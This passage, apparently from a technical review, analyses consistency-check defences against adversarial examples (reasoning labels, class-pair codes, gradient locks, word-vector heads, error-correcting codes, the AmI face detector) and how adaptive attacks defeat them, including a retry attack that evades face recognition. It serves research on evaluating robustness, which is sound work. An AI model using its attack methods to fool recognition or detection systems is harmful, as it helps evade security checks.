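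*Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2020) shares three authors with the previous year's paper, but makes its labels from the classes themselves instead of using ConceptNet. Each pair of classes gets one label, which is present if the image belongs to either class. CIFAR-10 has 45 such labels, nine of which apply to each class, with names like "dog/cat" and "dog/airplane". Most of the experiments add the label head to a trained classifier and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The threshold was 1.00 for CIFAR-10 and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, and 0.98 for CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes.

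| Dataset | Accuracy on all images | Coverage | Accuracy on accepted images | Accuracy on rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89% | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92% | 70% | 99% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59% | 84% | 65% | 30% |

When Nanda and colleagues rejected the same share of images using softmax confidence, calibrated by a standard method, accuracy on the remaining images was about the same. So on unaltered images, the extra labels seem to identify much the same hard cases as the classifier's confidence. People also found those images harder, correctly classifying 83% of the rejected CIFAR-10 images and 91% of the accepted ones when given one second to look.

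The check raises many false alarms. On Fashion-MNIST, 30% of unaltered images fail it, although the classifier labeled most of them correctly. The false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 is 9%, but even at that rate, if 1 in 1,000 inputs were an attack, at most about 1% of alarms would be correct.

Many ordinary mistakes also pass the consistency check. The network misclassified 11.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and in more than half of these cases (6.6% of all test images), the reasoning labels all matched the wrong class.

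Using a label for every three classes instead of every two raises the number of labels on CIFAR-10 from 45 to 120 but lowers coverage only from 91% to 89%. If labels failed independently, 91% coverage with 45 labels would mean that each label matched 99.8% of the time, and 120 such labels would all match on just 78% of images. The labels evidently fail together on ordinary images, so they may well change together under attack.

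### Attacks on the class head alone

To test robustness in the 2019 paper, Nanda and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 test images that the network classified correctly and altered them with FGSM to fool the class head. The check rejected more than 95% of the altered images and accepted the great majority of the originals.

The attack is single-step and doesn't account for the detector, and the paper gives no perturbation budget. The method relies on the idea that a perturbation aimed at the class may leave the reasoning labels unchanged. The detection rate doesn't show that this happened, because FGSM can easily disturb outputs it was not aimed at, and at t = 1.00 one flipped label out of 182 triggers a rejection. A test with random noise of the same size would have helped to distinguish reasoning labels that still matched the true class from labels that were scrambled.

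There is some evidence that attacking the class label also changes the other labels. Gulshad and colleagues attacked only a classifier, using an iterative version of FGSM, and then predicted attributes from the altered images using features from the same network. The predicted attributes shifted towards those of the wrong class. In one example, the predicted class changed from painted bunting to herring gull, and the predicted attributes changed from a red belly and blue head to a white belly and white head. Each class had one fixed list of attributes, as with the reasoning labels, but people had compiled these lists.

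The shift was not always complete. On a dataset of 200 bird species, choosing the species by its predicted attributes was clearly more accurate under attack than using the softmax classifier, especially when the perturbation was small. On two broader datasets, the difference was slight and varied with the kind of attack. An altered image can therefore end up with labels that match neither the old class nor the new one. A threshold of 1.00 catches these partial shifts, but a looser one misses some of them, so a detection rate measured at 1.00 probably overstates the rate at the thresholds that give better coverage.

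In 2020, Nanda and colleagues tried four attacks on the class head, using half of the test images that the classifier got right. Besides FGSM, PGD and the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, they used DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest class boundary until it has crossed it. These are the detection rates:

| Dataset | FGSM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 41% | 100% | 99% |
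| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 45% | 49% | 50% |

The 41% result shows the risk of relying on one attack. Most DeepFool images passed the CIFAR-10 check, even though DeepFool doesn't try to change the extra labels. The paper doesn't explain why. The result is odd because the Carlini-Wagner attack also looks for very small perturbations, and the check caught all of its images.

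The low rates on CIFAR-100 may come partly from the matching rule. A hundred classes form 4,950 pairs (the paper gives 4,095, apparently by mistake), and each class has 99 labels. If the network predicts no labels, it still matches any class on the 4,851 labels that class lacks, which is exactly 98% and just enough to pass. Each label is present in only about 2% of the training images, so the label head would tend to predict absence when the evidence for a label is weak. An attack that only weakens the evidence could therefore pass the check without producing any label of the new class.

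### Labels that follow from the class

The larger problem with both sets of labels is that the class determines them completely. Every training picture of a bus has the same reasoning vector, so the vector adds no information about the particular image beyond its class. A bus photographed from the front gets the label "seats" even if no seat is visible, and a silent dog gets "bark".

There are 2¹⁸² possible combinations of 182 labels, but at t = 1.00 the check accepts only ten, one for each class. A consistent attack that alters 20 or 60 labels at once therefore needs to reach one of the nine combinations that belong to wrong classes. Training showed the network only these ten combinations, so it learned to produce the nine that the attack can use. Training also pulls the output weights of labels with identical targets, such as "bark" and "canine" if only dogs have them, towards the same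 solution. The gradients of those labels are then nearly the same, which is the case in the linear model where moving another label takes almost no extra perturbation.

ConceptNet adds some knowledge about the classes, for example that cats and dogs are both pets. In 2019, Nanda and colleagues expected such shared labels to bring related classes closer in the hidden features. That might make the features more sensible, but it could also shorten the distance from cat to dog, which would help an attacker who accepts any wrong class.

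The 2020 experiments suggest that the meaning of the labels matters little to the check. Labels like "dog/airplane" don't describe a property that a person would name, yet checks built from them caught nearly all class-only attacks on two datasets, apart from DeepFool on CIFAR-10. The paper compares this approach to error-correcting output codes, which assign each class a codeword whose digits need not have any meaning.

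Reasoning labels copied from the class add no information about the individual training images, so they cannot explain a detection rate higher than Tramèr's theorem makes plausible.

Labels for individual images would supply some, but they would cost more to collect. The check would also have to accept several combinations per class, such as buses with and without visible seats, and each additional combination would give the attacker another target. Nanda and colleagues propose several label sets per class as future work, to allow for differences between images of the same class.

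Recent work does train concept outputs on separate examples of each concept. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) attach small linear classifiers for concepts such as "red" and "octagonal" to the hidden layers of a finished network. They then search for images on which the outputs break a rule, for example that anything without an octagonal shape is not a stop sign. The network can still classify such an image as a stop sign even though its concept outputs no longer indicate an octagon, a fault that an attack on the class alone would not reveal. They use these images to retrain the network instead of rejecting them, and report gains in robustness comparable to those from ordinary adversarial training, with better removal of misleading associations. Their attack deliberately produces inconsistent outputs, which a consistency check would catch, so it doesn't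 measure how hard it would be to fool the network while keeping its outputs consistent.

### Attacks on both heads

In 2019, Nanda and colleagues left attacks on the class and the reasoning labels together to future work, expecting them to be harder. The 2020 paper includes one. It modifies PGD to raise

L_class(x′, y) − L_label(x′, r)

where y is the correct class and r is the set of labels that the check would accept. Raising this quantity pushes the class away from the correct answer and the labels towards r. The attack stops as soon as the class is wrong and the labels match it.

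The attack can pass the check, but with much larger perturbations. For comparison, Nanda and colleagues also attacked a system that rejects images when its corrected softmax confidence is low. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the perturbation's L2 size.

| Dataset | Class only | Class and confidence check | Class and matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.31 ± 0.20 | 0.35 ± 0.20 | 5.31 ± 5.62 |
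| Fashion-MNIST | 0.26 ± 0.14 | 0.49 ± 0.22 | 3.16 ± 2.85 |

The best evidence for the extra labels is a comparison with confidence-based rejection, which does as well on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who knew about the defence needed a perturbation only 13% larger to get past confidence-based rejection, but one 17 times as large to make the class and reasoning labels match.

The factor of 17 looks too high for the labels alone to explain. Any two CIFAR-10 classes differ in 16 of the 45 pair labels, so the attacker has to change 17 outputs, including the class. In the linear model, changing 17 equally sensitive outputs with perpendicular gradients takes a perturbation about four times as long as changing one, and labels that re-encode the class should require less. The real network is not linear, and the labels may be harder to flip than the class. But an attack that finds larger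 perturbations than necessary would also produce a high figure, and several features of the paper's attack could have this effect.

As the paper describes the procedure, r belongs to whichever class the network currently predicts. At the start this is still the correct class, so the label term favours keeping the labels unchanged while the class term favours changing the class. After the class changes, the class term still favours moving away from the correct class, but not towards any particular wrong one, and this can use up perturbation needed to change the labels. The attack does not balance the two terms or try to shrink the perturbation after it succeeds. A stronger attack would minimise the joint objective for each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with a margin term for every output. No independent group seems to have tested the detector in this way or repeated either experiment.

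The averages also don't show how many images are easy to attack. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the distance is larger than the mean. Because distances cannot be negative, this indicates that some very large perturbations raise the average and that many images need much smaller ones. The usual L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of at most 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or 3.5 if they run from −1 to 1, as they did after preprocessing in these experiments. The average consistent attack exceeds the limit on either scale. But a defender needs to know the share of images on which the attack succeeds within a fixed budget, and the paper reports only distances.

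Nanda and colleagues argue that the larger perturbations defeat the attacker's purpose because people can see them. They showed 25 online workers 50 altered CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST images and their originals, magnified and one at a time. The workers identified images altered by the class-only attack with 49.8% accuracy, no better than guessing. For the consistent attack, their accuracy was 85%, rising to 95.7% when they saw the original and altered images side by side. This visibility helps only when somebody inspects the images, because a visible perturbation fools a fully automatic system as well as an invisible one does, as long as the labels match.

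## Class labels checked against a second code for the same class

If labels like "dog/airplane" can work without a meaning of their own, a designer can replace dozens of them with a single arbitrary code for the class. Wang and colleagues, whose yes-or-no check was an earlier example, do roughly this with a detector that compares the predicted class with one auxiliary label, the name of a different class.

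### Pairing each class with an unlikely one

To choose the pairs, Wang and colleagues alter the training images with FGSM, run an ordinary classifier on them, and average its softmax outputs F over the Nᵢ altered images x′ of each class i:

pᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) · Σ F(x′)

The result has one entry per class and shows which classes the classifier tends to assign to attacked images of class i. The class with the lowest entry becomes the partner of class i. For example, if altered cat images are often classified as dogs but almost never as ships, the partner of "cat" is "ship". A lookup table called the Classmap lists each class with its partner. Wang and colleagues also built the table from three other attacks and found similar patterns of confusion.

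A second head learns to output the label that the table pairs with the image's class. If the table pairs "cat" with "ship" and "dog" with "truck", an unaltered image of a cat should produce "cat" from the class head and "ship" from the second head. An attack that changes only the class head's output, from "cat" to "dog", produces "dog" and "ship". The system rejects the image because the table doesn't pair those labels. To pass the image off as a dog, an attacker has to produce "dog" and "truck" together.

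Wang and colleagues argue that the least likely class is the hardest one to reach, so a network trained to pair each class with its least likely class should be harder to fool. But the second head's output layer starts from random weights, so if it is trained to output "truck" for every dog, its "truck" output learns to detect dogs. As long as every class has a different partner, the second head is an ordinary class head with its outputs renamed, and any other one-to-one pairing should work just as well.

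The rule also picks each partner separately, so two classes can end up with the same one. If "cat" and "dog" were both paired with "ship", an attacker could change the predicted class from "cat" to "dog" without changing the second head's output. A one-to-one table would prevent that, but the partner would still follow from the class and so add no information about the image.

### Training the second head to disagree

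The two heads share everything up to the last hidden layer. With J for the cross-entropy loss, y for the correct class and r for its partner, training minimises

0.4 · J(x, y) + 0.4 · J(x′, y) + 0.2 · ½ [J(x, r) − J(x′, r)]

The first term trains the class head to classify the unaltered image x. The second does the same for an altered version x′, which is regenerated from the current gradients during training. This is a form of adversarial training. The last term, which contains a minus sign, trains the second head to give the partner on an unaltered image and anything else on an altered one.

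So the second head is partly a detector trained on examples of one attack, whereas Nanda and colleagues trained their reasoning-label heads only on ordinary pictures. Training on attack examples may raise the detection rate for attacks that resemble FGSM without making a consistent attack any harder.

With ten classes, the table lists ten of the 100 possible pairs of answers, so for any predicted class, one of the ten second labels passes. An attack that scrambled the second head at random would therefore get past the check about one time in ten, whereas scrambling 182 reasoning labels would almost never produce a full match.

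### Detection rates and false alarms

Wang and colleagues tested small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacks in the table below ignore the second head. FGSM used an ε of 0.05, and "iterative FGSM" repeats the FGSM step several times.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, FGSM | 98.7% | 75.2% |
| Detection rate, iterative FGSM | 94.4% | 72.6% |
| Detection rate, DeepFool | 95.2% | 73.8% |
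| False positive rate | 0.09% | 3.92% |
| Accuracy without the defence | 99.4% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy with the defence | 99.4% | 76.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, the check detects up to 98.7% of "high confidence" adversarial examples. That rate is for FGSM on MNIST, and FGSM is not designed to produce high-confidence examples. On CIFAR-10 the check missed about a quarter of the altered images, which is worse than the one in ten expected from random scrambling. In some of these cases the second label probably changed along with the class. In others the attack may have failed and left both labels correct, since the rates include any altered images that did not fool the classifier.

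The high-confidence examples come from the Carlini-Wagner attack with a margin κ of up to 40. Wang and colleagues mixed 1,000 of these altered images with 1,000 unaltered ones and measured precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, or the detection rate. They report precision above 75% on CIFAR-10. A precision near 75% would not fit the false positive rate of 3.92% in the table. At a detection rate of 95%, it would mean 317 false alarms among the 1,000 unaltered images, or about 32%, while a false positive rate of 3.92% would mean 39 false alarms and a precision of 96%. With 39 false alarms, precision would drop to 75% only if the detector caught no more than 12% of the attacks. So either "above 75%" is a very loose lower limit, or the check raised many more false alarms in this test than in the other.

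The difference between the two datasets matters a lot when attacks are rare. If 1 input in 1,000 is an FGSM attack, about 52% of the alarms on MNIST would be correct, compared with 2% on CIFAR-10.

The accuracy figures also show how closely the two heads agree. With the defence, 23.5% of the answers on unaltered CIFAR-10 images were wrong, yet the check rejected only 3.92% of the images. Even if every rejected image was a mistake, more than 80% of the network's mistakes passed. When the class head mistakes a cat for a dog, the second head usually gives the label paired with "dog". Evidently, the network often makes the matching errors an attacker wants even without an attack.

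Wang and colleagues also considered attackers who have no access to the network and make adversarial examples on a substitute network. Against FGSM and DeepFool, the defence raised the class head's accuracy on altered MNIST images from about 34% to 96%, mostly, it seems, through adversarial training. Against Carlini-Wagner examples with κ at 40, accuracy was 12.6% with or without the defence, so only the consistency check can stop high-confidence attacks of this kind.

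### The combined loss and the gradient lock

An attacker who knows about the second head can use the joint objective, which here has just two terms:

η₁L₁(Z(x′), t) + η₂L₂(Z′(x′), t′)

Z and Z′ are the logits of the two heads, t is the wrong class the attacker wants, t′ is its partner, and η₁ and η₂ are weights. Wang and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that the attacker knows the partners. It doesn't seem strong for an attacker who has the network, because running a few ordinary pictures of each class through it reveals all the partners. Wang and colleagues accept, based on the form of the gradient, that the combined loss defeats the plain version of the check.

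Their answer is a "gradient lock", an extra unit g between the two heads. It takes the second head's logits, passes them through two fully connected layers, and multiplies the result element by element with the class logits:

Z* = Z × g(Z′)

The system now reads the class from Z* and checks it against Z′ as before. By the chain rule, the gradient of the combined loss with respect to the image becomes

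η₁ (∂L₁/∂Z*)(∂Z*/∂Z)(∂Z/∂x′) + [ η₁ (∂L₁/∂Z*)(∂Z*/∂Z′) + η₂ (∂L₂/∂Z′) ] (∂Z′/∂x′)

The gradient of the class loss used to reach the pixels only through Z. Now it also passes through Z′, as does the gradient of the loss on the partner. Wang and colleagues argue that this should stop an attacker for two reasons. The longer path makes the gradient vanish (shrink towards zero), and the two heads interfere because each step adjusts Z using the old value of Z′, and vice versa.

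The second reason is weak because every gradient method computes the change to each pixel as if the other pixels stayed fixed, and this works when the steps are small. The formula above is the exact gradient of the locked network, including interactions. Nothing in it prevents a search from making progress unless the gradient values become too small to use.

In the test, the Carlini-Wagner attack minimised the combined loss on 100 MNIST images at nine values of κ from 0 to 40. A run counted as a failure if it found no solution or returned an entirely black or white image.

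| | Undefended network | Network with gradient lock |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class, κ = 0 | 100% | 8% |
| Any wrong class, κ from 5 to 40 | 100% | 0% |
| Randomly chosen wrong class, κ = 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Randomly chosen wrong class, κ from 5 to 40 | 90–100% | 0% |

The attack's 0% success rate reflects a failure of the search, because valid solutions existed. The Carlini-Wagner attack penalizes large perturbations but sets no upper limit on them, so the attacker may change a 3 into anything, including an ordinary picture of a 7. The network classifies 99.4% of ordinary digits correctly and the check accepts more than 99.9% of them, so an ordinary 7 is nearly always a valid solution for an attacker who wants a 7 at κ = 0. Yet the search found no solution for any of the 100 images.

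Wang and colleagues concede in a footnote that their method relies on gradient masking, "which is not the best way of defence". They add that an attack can still find adversarial examples if it ranks pixels by their influence on the outputs instead of descending a loss. They report aware attacks only for MNIST, not for CIFAR-10, where the plain check already missed a quarter of the unaware attacks.

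### Why masked gradients are weak evidence

A defence masks gradients if it leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. The adversarial examples still exist, and any method that finds them without that gradient will succeed. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, each presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

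Athalye and colleagues distinguish gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that vary at random, and gradients that vanish or explode in a very deep computation. Wang and colleagues claim that their lock makes gradients vanish. Of the nine defences Athalye and colleagues examined, PixelDefend is the closest comparison to the lock. It runs a generative model over each image to clean it before classification. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031. They dismissed attacks that compute gradients through the whole system, partly because those gradients would vanish. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 9%.

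In their technique, the attacker runs the image forward through the real system but replaces the troublesome part with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a cleaning step changes the image only slightly, the approximation can treat that step as doing nothing. The gradient still points roughly the right way, but it is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps.

Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms of masking. An attack with many small steps fails to beat a single step, or an attacker with full access does worse than one without. Raising the limit on the perturbation doesn't raise the success rate. An attack with no limit sometimes fails, which means the attack needs improving. The gradient lock shows this last symptom very clearly.

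An attacker has several obvious ways around the lock. One is to treat the multiplier g(Z′) as a constant when computing the gradient of the class loss, which removes the second route and restores the plain version's two-term objective. Another is to train a copy of the network without the lock, attack the copy, and transfer the adversarial examples. High-confidence examples from a substitute fooled the class head on most MNIST images, but whether the partner label would transfer too is unknown.

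The most direct attack targets the network's internal features rather than the outputs of its heads. Tramèr and colleagues found that many detectors fail when the attacker picks an ordinary image of another class and alters the input until its internal features match that image's. In the network of Wang and colleagues, both heads start from the same last hidden layer, and the lock works only on their outputs. If the features in that layer match those of an ordinary 7, then Z, Z′ and Z* will also match those of an ordinary 7, and the pair will be in the table. The attacker doesn't need a gradient through the lock. Nobody appears to have tried this attack on this detector, so it is not known how large a perturbation it would take.

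Without such a test, the argument that the detector resists attackers who know about it rests only on the plain version, which its designers consider broken, and a component that hides the gradient.

### Five word vectors for one class

A second code can also carry some meaning. One example is a word embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word, computed from large amounts of text so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (Shalev, Adi and Keshet, 2018) replaces the usual class output with five heads on a shared backbone, each predicting a different embedding of the class name. The five embeddings come from three methods and several collections of text, including news articles and Wikipedia.

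Training minimises the sum of five cosine distances, one per head, between the predicted vector fₖ(x) and the true vector eₖ(y):

Σₖ ½ (1 − cos(fₖ(x), eₖ(y)))

The cosine depends only on the direction of a vector, so the distance is 0 if the two point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite ways. To classify an image, the system picks the class with the smallest sum. The length of the predicted vectors plays no part in this, which leaves it free to serve as a warning sign. Shalev and colleagues noticed that the vectors were shorter for images that the network misclassified and for images unlike its training data. They add up the squared lengths,

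Σₖ ‖fₖ(x)‖²

and reject the image if the sum is below a threshold.

For adversarial examples, Shalev and colleagues also tried a rule that, unlike this score, compares the five predictions with each other. It rejects an image unless all five heads' predictions correspond to the same class. They used the 645 ImageNet classes that had ready-made embeddings. They made the adversarial examples with FGSM at an ε of 0.007 on a different network, so the attacker had no access to the detector or even its backbone. For comparison, they applied the same rule to five ordinary classifiers trained separately.

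| | Five word vectors | Five ordinary classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate with full agreement required | 62.04% | 43.88% |
| False positive rate with full agreement required | 15.16% | 11.69% |
| Detection rate at a 3% false positive rate | 28.64% | 15.41% |

Different codes for the same class produce more disagreement under attack than five copies of the same code. Shalev and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples transfer less easily between heads that learned different targets. The advantage is clearest at a false positive rate of 3%, where the detection rate nearly doubles, but the check still misses more than 70% of the altered images. The advantage almost disappears with the length score, which had an AUC of 0.896, against 0.887 for the ordinary classifiers. At a false positive rate of 5%, both systems missed about 57% of the altered images.

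This is close to the easiest attack a detector could face. The perturbation is a single small step computed on another network, and some of the altered images probably did not fool the detector's classifier. Shalev and colleagues left out attackers with access because, as they say, they wanted to detect adversarial examples and not to defend against them.

Such an attacker could simply reuse the training loss above with a wrong class in place of y, which pulls all five heads towards a consistent wrong answer. Embeddings may also make that answer easier to reach. Cats and dogs appear in similar sentences in any collection of text, so their vectors are probably similar in all five embeddings, and each head's output has to turn through a smaller angle to move from one to the other.

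Tramèr and colleagues attacked a related classifier that gives each class one fixed vector and picks the class whose vector is nearest to the network's output. Ordinary attacks did poorly against it, but minimising the distance to each wrong class's vector in turn reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 0.5% at an L∞ budget of 0.031. That classifier had one vector per class instead of five and never rejected an image, but the same attack can be applied directly to five vectors by minimising the sum of the distances.

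### Codes designed to be far apart

Engineers who send data over noisy lines choose codewords that differ in many places, so that a few flipped bits cannot turn one message into another. Verma and Swami (2019) apply this idea to class labels in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. In an ordinary classifier, the code for each class has a 1 for that class and a 0 for every other class, so any two codes differ in only two places. Verma and Swami instead take the codewords from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows differ in exactly half their entries. With 32 bits per class, any two classes differ in 16 bits, which is about the most possible for a code of that length with many classes.

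The network outputs a value between −1 and 1 for each bit. The system multiplies the outputs by the bits of each codeword, sums the products, and picks the class with the highest total. Four networks each supply a quarter of the bits, because bits from a single network tend to be wrong together. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, a single network with a 16-bit code classified 9.9% of the images correctly, compared with 7.0% for an ordinary classifier. Four networks reached 51.5% with the same code and 57.4% with a 32-bit code. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached 47.0% in the same comparison.

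Under the linear model, this design should be hard to attack because the codewords are far apart and, without a shared backbone, the gradients of the bits are less likely to align. Verma and Swami ruled out gradient masking because accuracy fell steeply as the perturbation budget grew.

Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same curve. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, accuracy was still nearly 40%. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly for more than one class. The attack therefore failed to find adversarial examples that certainly exist.

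The cause was the way the implementation computed the loss. It passed each output through a sigmoid, took a logarithm, applied softmax and took another logarithm, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and switched to the Carlini-Wagner margin loss. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 20% with perturbations of up to 0.031. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starting points for each, and counted the attack as successful if any step fooled the system. This reduced accuracy to below 5%, compared with the 57% that Verma and Swami had reported.

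The masking here was accidental, unlike the deliberate masking by Wang and colleagues, but the two look alike from outside. Later codes need the same scrutiny. *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) reports up to 17.4 percentage points more accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 than the method of Verma and Swami. But a better attack reduces that method's accuracy to under 5%, so the lead means little unless the new code has been tested against the same attack.

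Verma and Swami's system always gives an answer, so it corrects errors but doesn't detect them. Tramèr and colleagues ask, without answering, whether it would be more robust if it rejected every image whose bits did not all match a codeword. That change would turn the system into a consistency check. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) pursues a related idea, combining error correction with the option to reject.

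The linear model suggests that the strict rule would help only a little. If a system rounds 32 outputs to bits and picks the nearest codeword, an attacker has to flip 9 of the 16 bits that separate two classes, or all 16 under the strict rule. If the bits are equally sensitive and their gradients are perpendicular, the required perturbation grows by a factor of √(16/9), or about 1.33. The gain should be even smaller for Verma and Swami's decoder, which adds up unrounded outputs, so an attacker already has to weaken most of the 16 bits to change the class. The strict rule would also reduce coverage, as a threshold of 1.00 does with reasoning labels.

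## Face identities checked by way of facial attributes

A detector can also predict the same type of label in two ways and compare the results. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) run a face recogniser twice on each photograph. In the second run, they scale up the internal values that respond to visible attributes, such as the eyes and nose, and scale down others. If the two runs produce different identities, their detector, AmI, rejects the photograph.

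The reasoning is that people recognise a face by its eyes, nose and mouth, and a perturbation too small to see hardly alters these. If the perturbation still changes the network's answer, it presumably does so through features that people don't use. Weakening those features should then change the answer again.

AmI checks a face by comparing the identities from two runs of the network, and the attributes only affect how the second run reaches its answer. It predicts no attribute labels during the check, whereas Nanda and colleagues, a year later, compared the class with predicted properties, which served as reasoning labels. AmI is therefore closer to feature squeezing, which compares a model's outputs on an image and its filtered copies, than to a check against a table of allowed combinations. An attacker can pass the check by getting the same wrong identity from both runs, and that identity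 can be any of more than 2,500 people.

### Finding the neurons for a nose

Tao and colleagues worked with VGG-Face, a widely used face recognition network. Its layers have 13,888 neurons, and in most layers each neuron is a filter that produces a grid of values. To find the neurons that respond to an attribute such as the nose, they edited photographs in two ways.

They first pasted other people's noses into a base photograph. A neuron that tracks the nose should react, so they kept the neurons whose values changed by more than the median for their layer. Then they pasted the base photograph's nose into pictures of other people. A neuron that tracks only the nose should stay close to its value in the base photograph, so this time they kept the neurons that changed by no more than the median. With f for a neuron's value, the two conditions are

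|f(base) − f(base with another nose)| > median for the layer

|f(base) − f(another face with the base nose)| ≤ median for the layer

Tao and colleagues call the neurons that meet both conditions the witnesses of the attribute. Using a majority vote over ten training images, they found between 58 and 104 witnesses each for the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth. Together, these make up only about 2% of the network's neurons, even without allowing for overlaps.

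The witnesses carry information about the attributes. A small classifier given only their values correctly identified whether a face image contained a given attribute 93.5% to 99% of the time, compared with 83% to 95.5% for the layer normally used as the network's description of a face. On photographs of people from a different dataset, the advantage was only 1 to 6 percentage points. These classifiers were only a test of the witnesses and are not part of the detector.

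### The second network

The second network has the same weights as the first and needs no training. In each layer, a witness with value v grows to

v′ = 1.15v + (1 − e^(−(v − min) / (βσ))) · v

and any other neuron whose value exceeds the witnesses' mean μ shrinks to

v′ = e^(−(v − μ) / (ασ)) · v

Here σ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' values, min is the smallest value, and α and β are hyperparameters, which the designer sets by hand. Tao and colleagues give α as 100 and β as 60, which makes both changes fairly small. The value of a witness two standard deviations above the minimum rises by 18%, and the value of a non-witness neuron two standard deviations above the mean falls by 2%. A smaller β strengthens the witnesses more, so the same witness's value would rise by 37% at a β of 8 and by 48% at a β of 5.

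In the pooling layers, which summarise the grids of values, AmI also trims the edges of the non-witness grids and stretches what remains back to the original size. For example, a 28 by 28 grid loses a margin of 2 on every side. This disturbs nearly all the features in those layers, much as a smoothing filter disturbs an image.

### Detection rates against unaware attacks

Tao and colleagues made 100 adversarial examples for each attack without taking the second network into account. The attacks included a printed-style patch, patterned glasses, and perturbations spread over the image. Where the table gives two figures, they are for two ways of choosing the target identity.

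| Detection rate (%) | AmI | Weakening only | Strengthening only | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97, 98 | 94, 97 | 8, 19 | 77, 71 |
| Glasses | 85, 85 | 71, 76 | 16, 19 | 73, 58 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 91, 95 | 83, 89 | 90, 94 | 68, 65 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 99, 99 | 99, 97 | 97, 100 | 60, 50 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 97, 100 | 97, 96 | 76, 87 | 42, 37 |
| FGSM | 91 | 86 | 46 | 36 |
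| Iterative FGSM | 90 | 87 | 41 | 20 |
| **False positive rate (%)** | 9.91 | 7.87 | 2.33 | 23.32 |

AmI's detection rate averaged 94%, compared with 55% for feature squeezing, and it raised fewer than half as many false alarms. It still rejected about one in ten genuine photographs. Its false positive rate was 8.97% on 1,000 photographs from CelebA, a separate collection of celebrity faces.

It is less clear that the attributes are responsible for the results. Weakening alone accounted for most of the effect, and the weakening results include the trimming and stretching, which Tao and colleagues did not test separately. Strengthening the witnesses had almost no effect against patches and glasses. One reviewer asked why in NeurIPS's published reviews of *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018), but none of the three asked for a test against an attacker who knew about the second network.

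Tao and colleagues also left out one attribute's witnesses at a time. Detection rates mostly fell by less than 5 percentage points, which they took as a sign of robustness. But the false positive rate rose from 9.91% to between 18% and 27%, so the detector depends on all four attributes.

### Carlini's retries

The abstract of Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, consists of the word "No." The attack is simple:

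1. Pick a wrong identity at random.
2. Use the original network alone to make an adversarial example that it assigns to that identity with high confidence.
3. Run the result through both networks. If they give the same wrong name, stop. Otherwise start again with another random identity.

The attack succeeded every time, after a median of 25 attempts. AmI's detection rate was therefore 0%, lower than the 9.9% of ordinary photographs it rejects. The perturbations stayed within an L∞ limit of 0.01, about a third of what most other work allows. Tao and colleagues had not stated a limit in their paper and gave Carlini this figure privately.

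Carlini describes the attack as oblivious to the defence because the attacker generates each image without using the second network. That network still determines which image the attacker keeps, so the attacker needs to see the detector's decisions but not its gradients.

The result covers only attackers who will accept being misidentified as anyone, such as someone avoiding recognition by a camera. It does not cover someone trying to unlock a particular person's phone. An impostor could keep the target fixed and vary something else between tries, such as the starting photograph, but Carlini did not test this.

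### Why repeated tries defeat the check

Suppose that the check catches each try with the same probability d, and that the tries are independent, so that one failure says nothing about the next try. The chance that at least one of n tries gets through is then

1 − dⁿ

| Detection rate per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 25 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 6% | 46% | 79% | 99.8% |
| 97.3% | 2.7% | 24% | 50% | 94% |
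| 99% | 1% | 10% | 22% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 2.5% | 10% |

A median of 25 attempts corresponds to the second row. On these assumptions, AmI stopped about 97% of Carlini's individual attempts, which is in line with the 97% and 100% that Tao and colleagues measured for the L∞ attack. Both papers can be right, because Carlini's 0% is based on only the last image of each search.

The independence assumption is doubtful because tries that start from the same photograph have a lot in common, and some photographs are probably much easier to attack than others. If so, the median does not correspond to a single detection rate, and the hardest photographs take far more tries than the formula predicts. Carlini's attack eventually succeeded on every photograph in the test.

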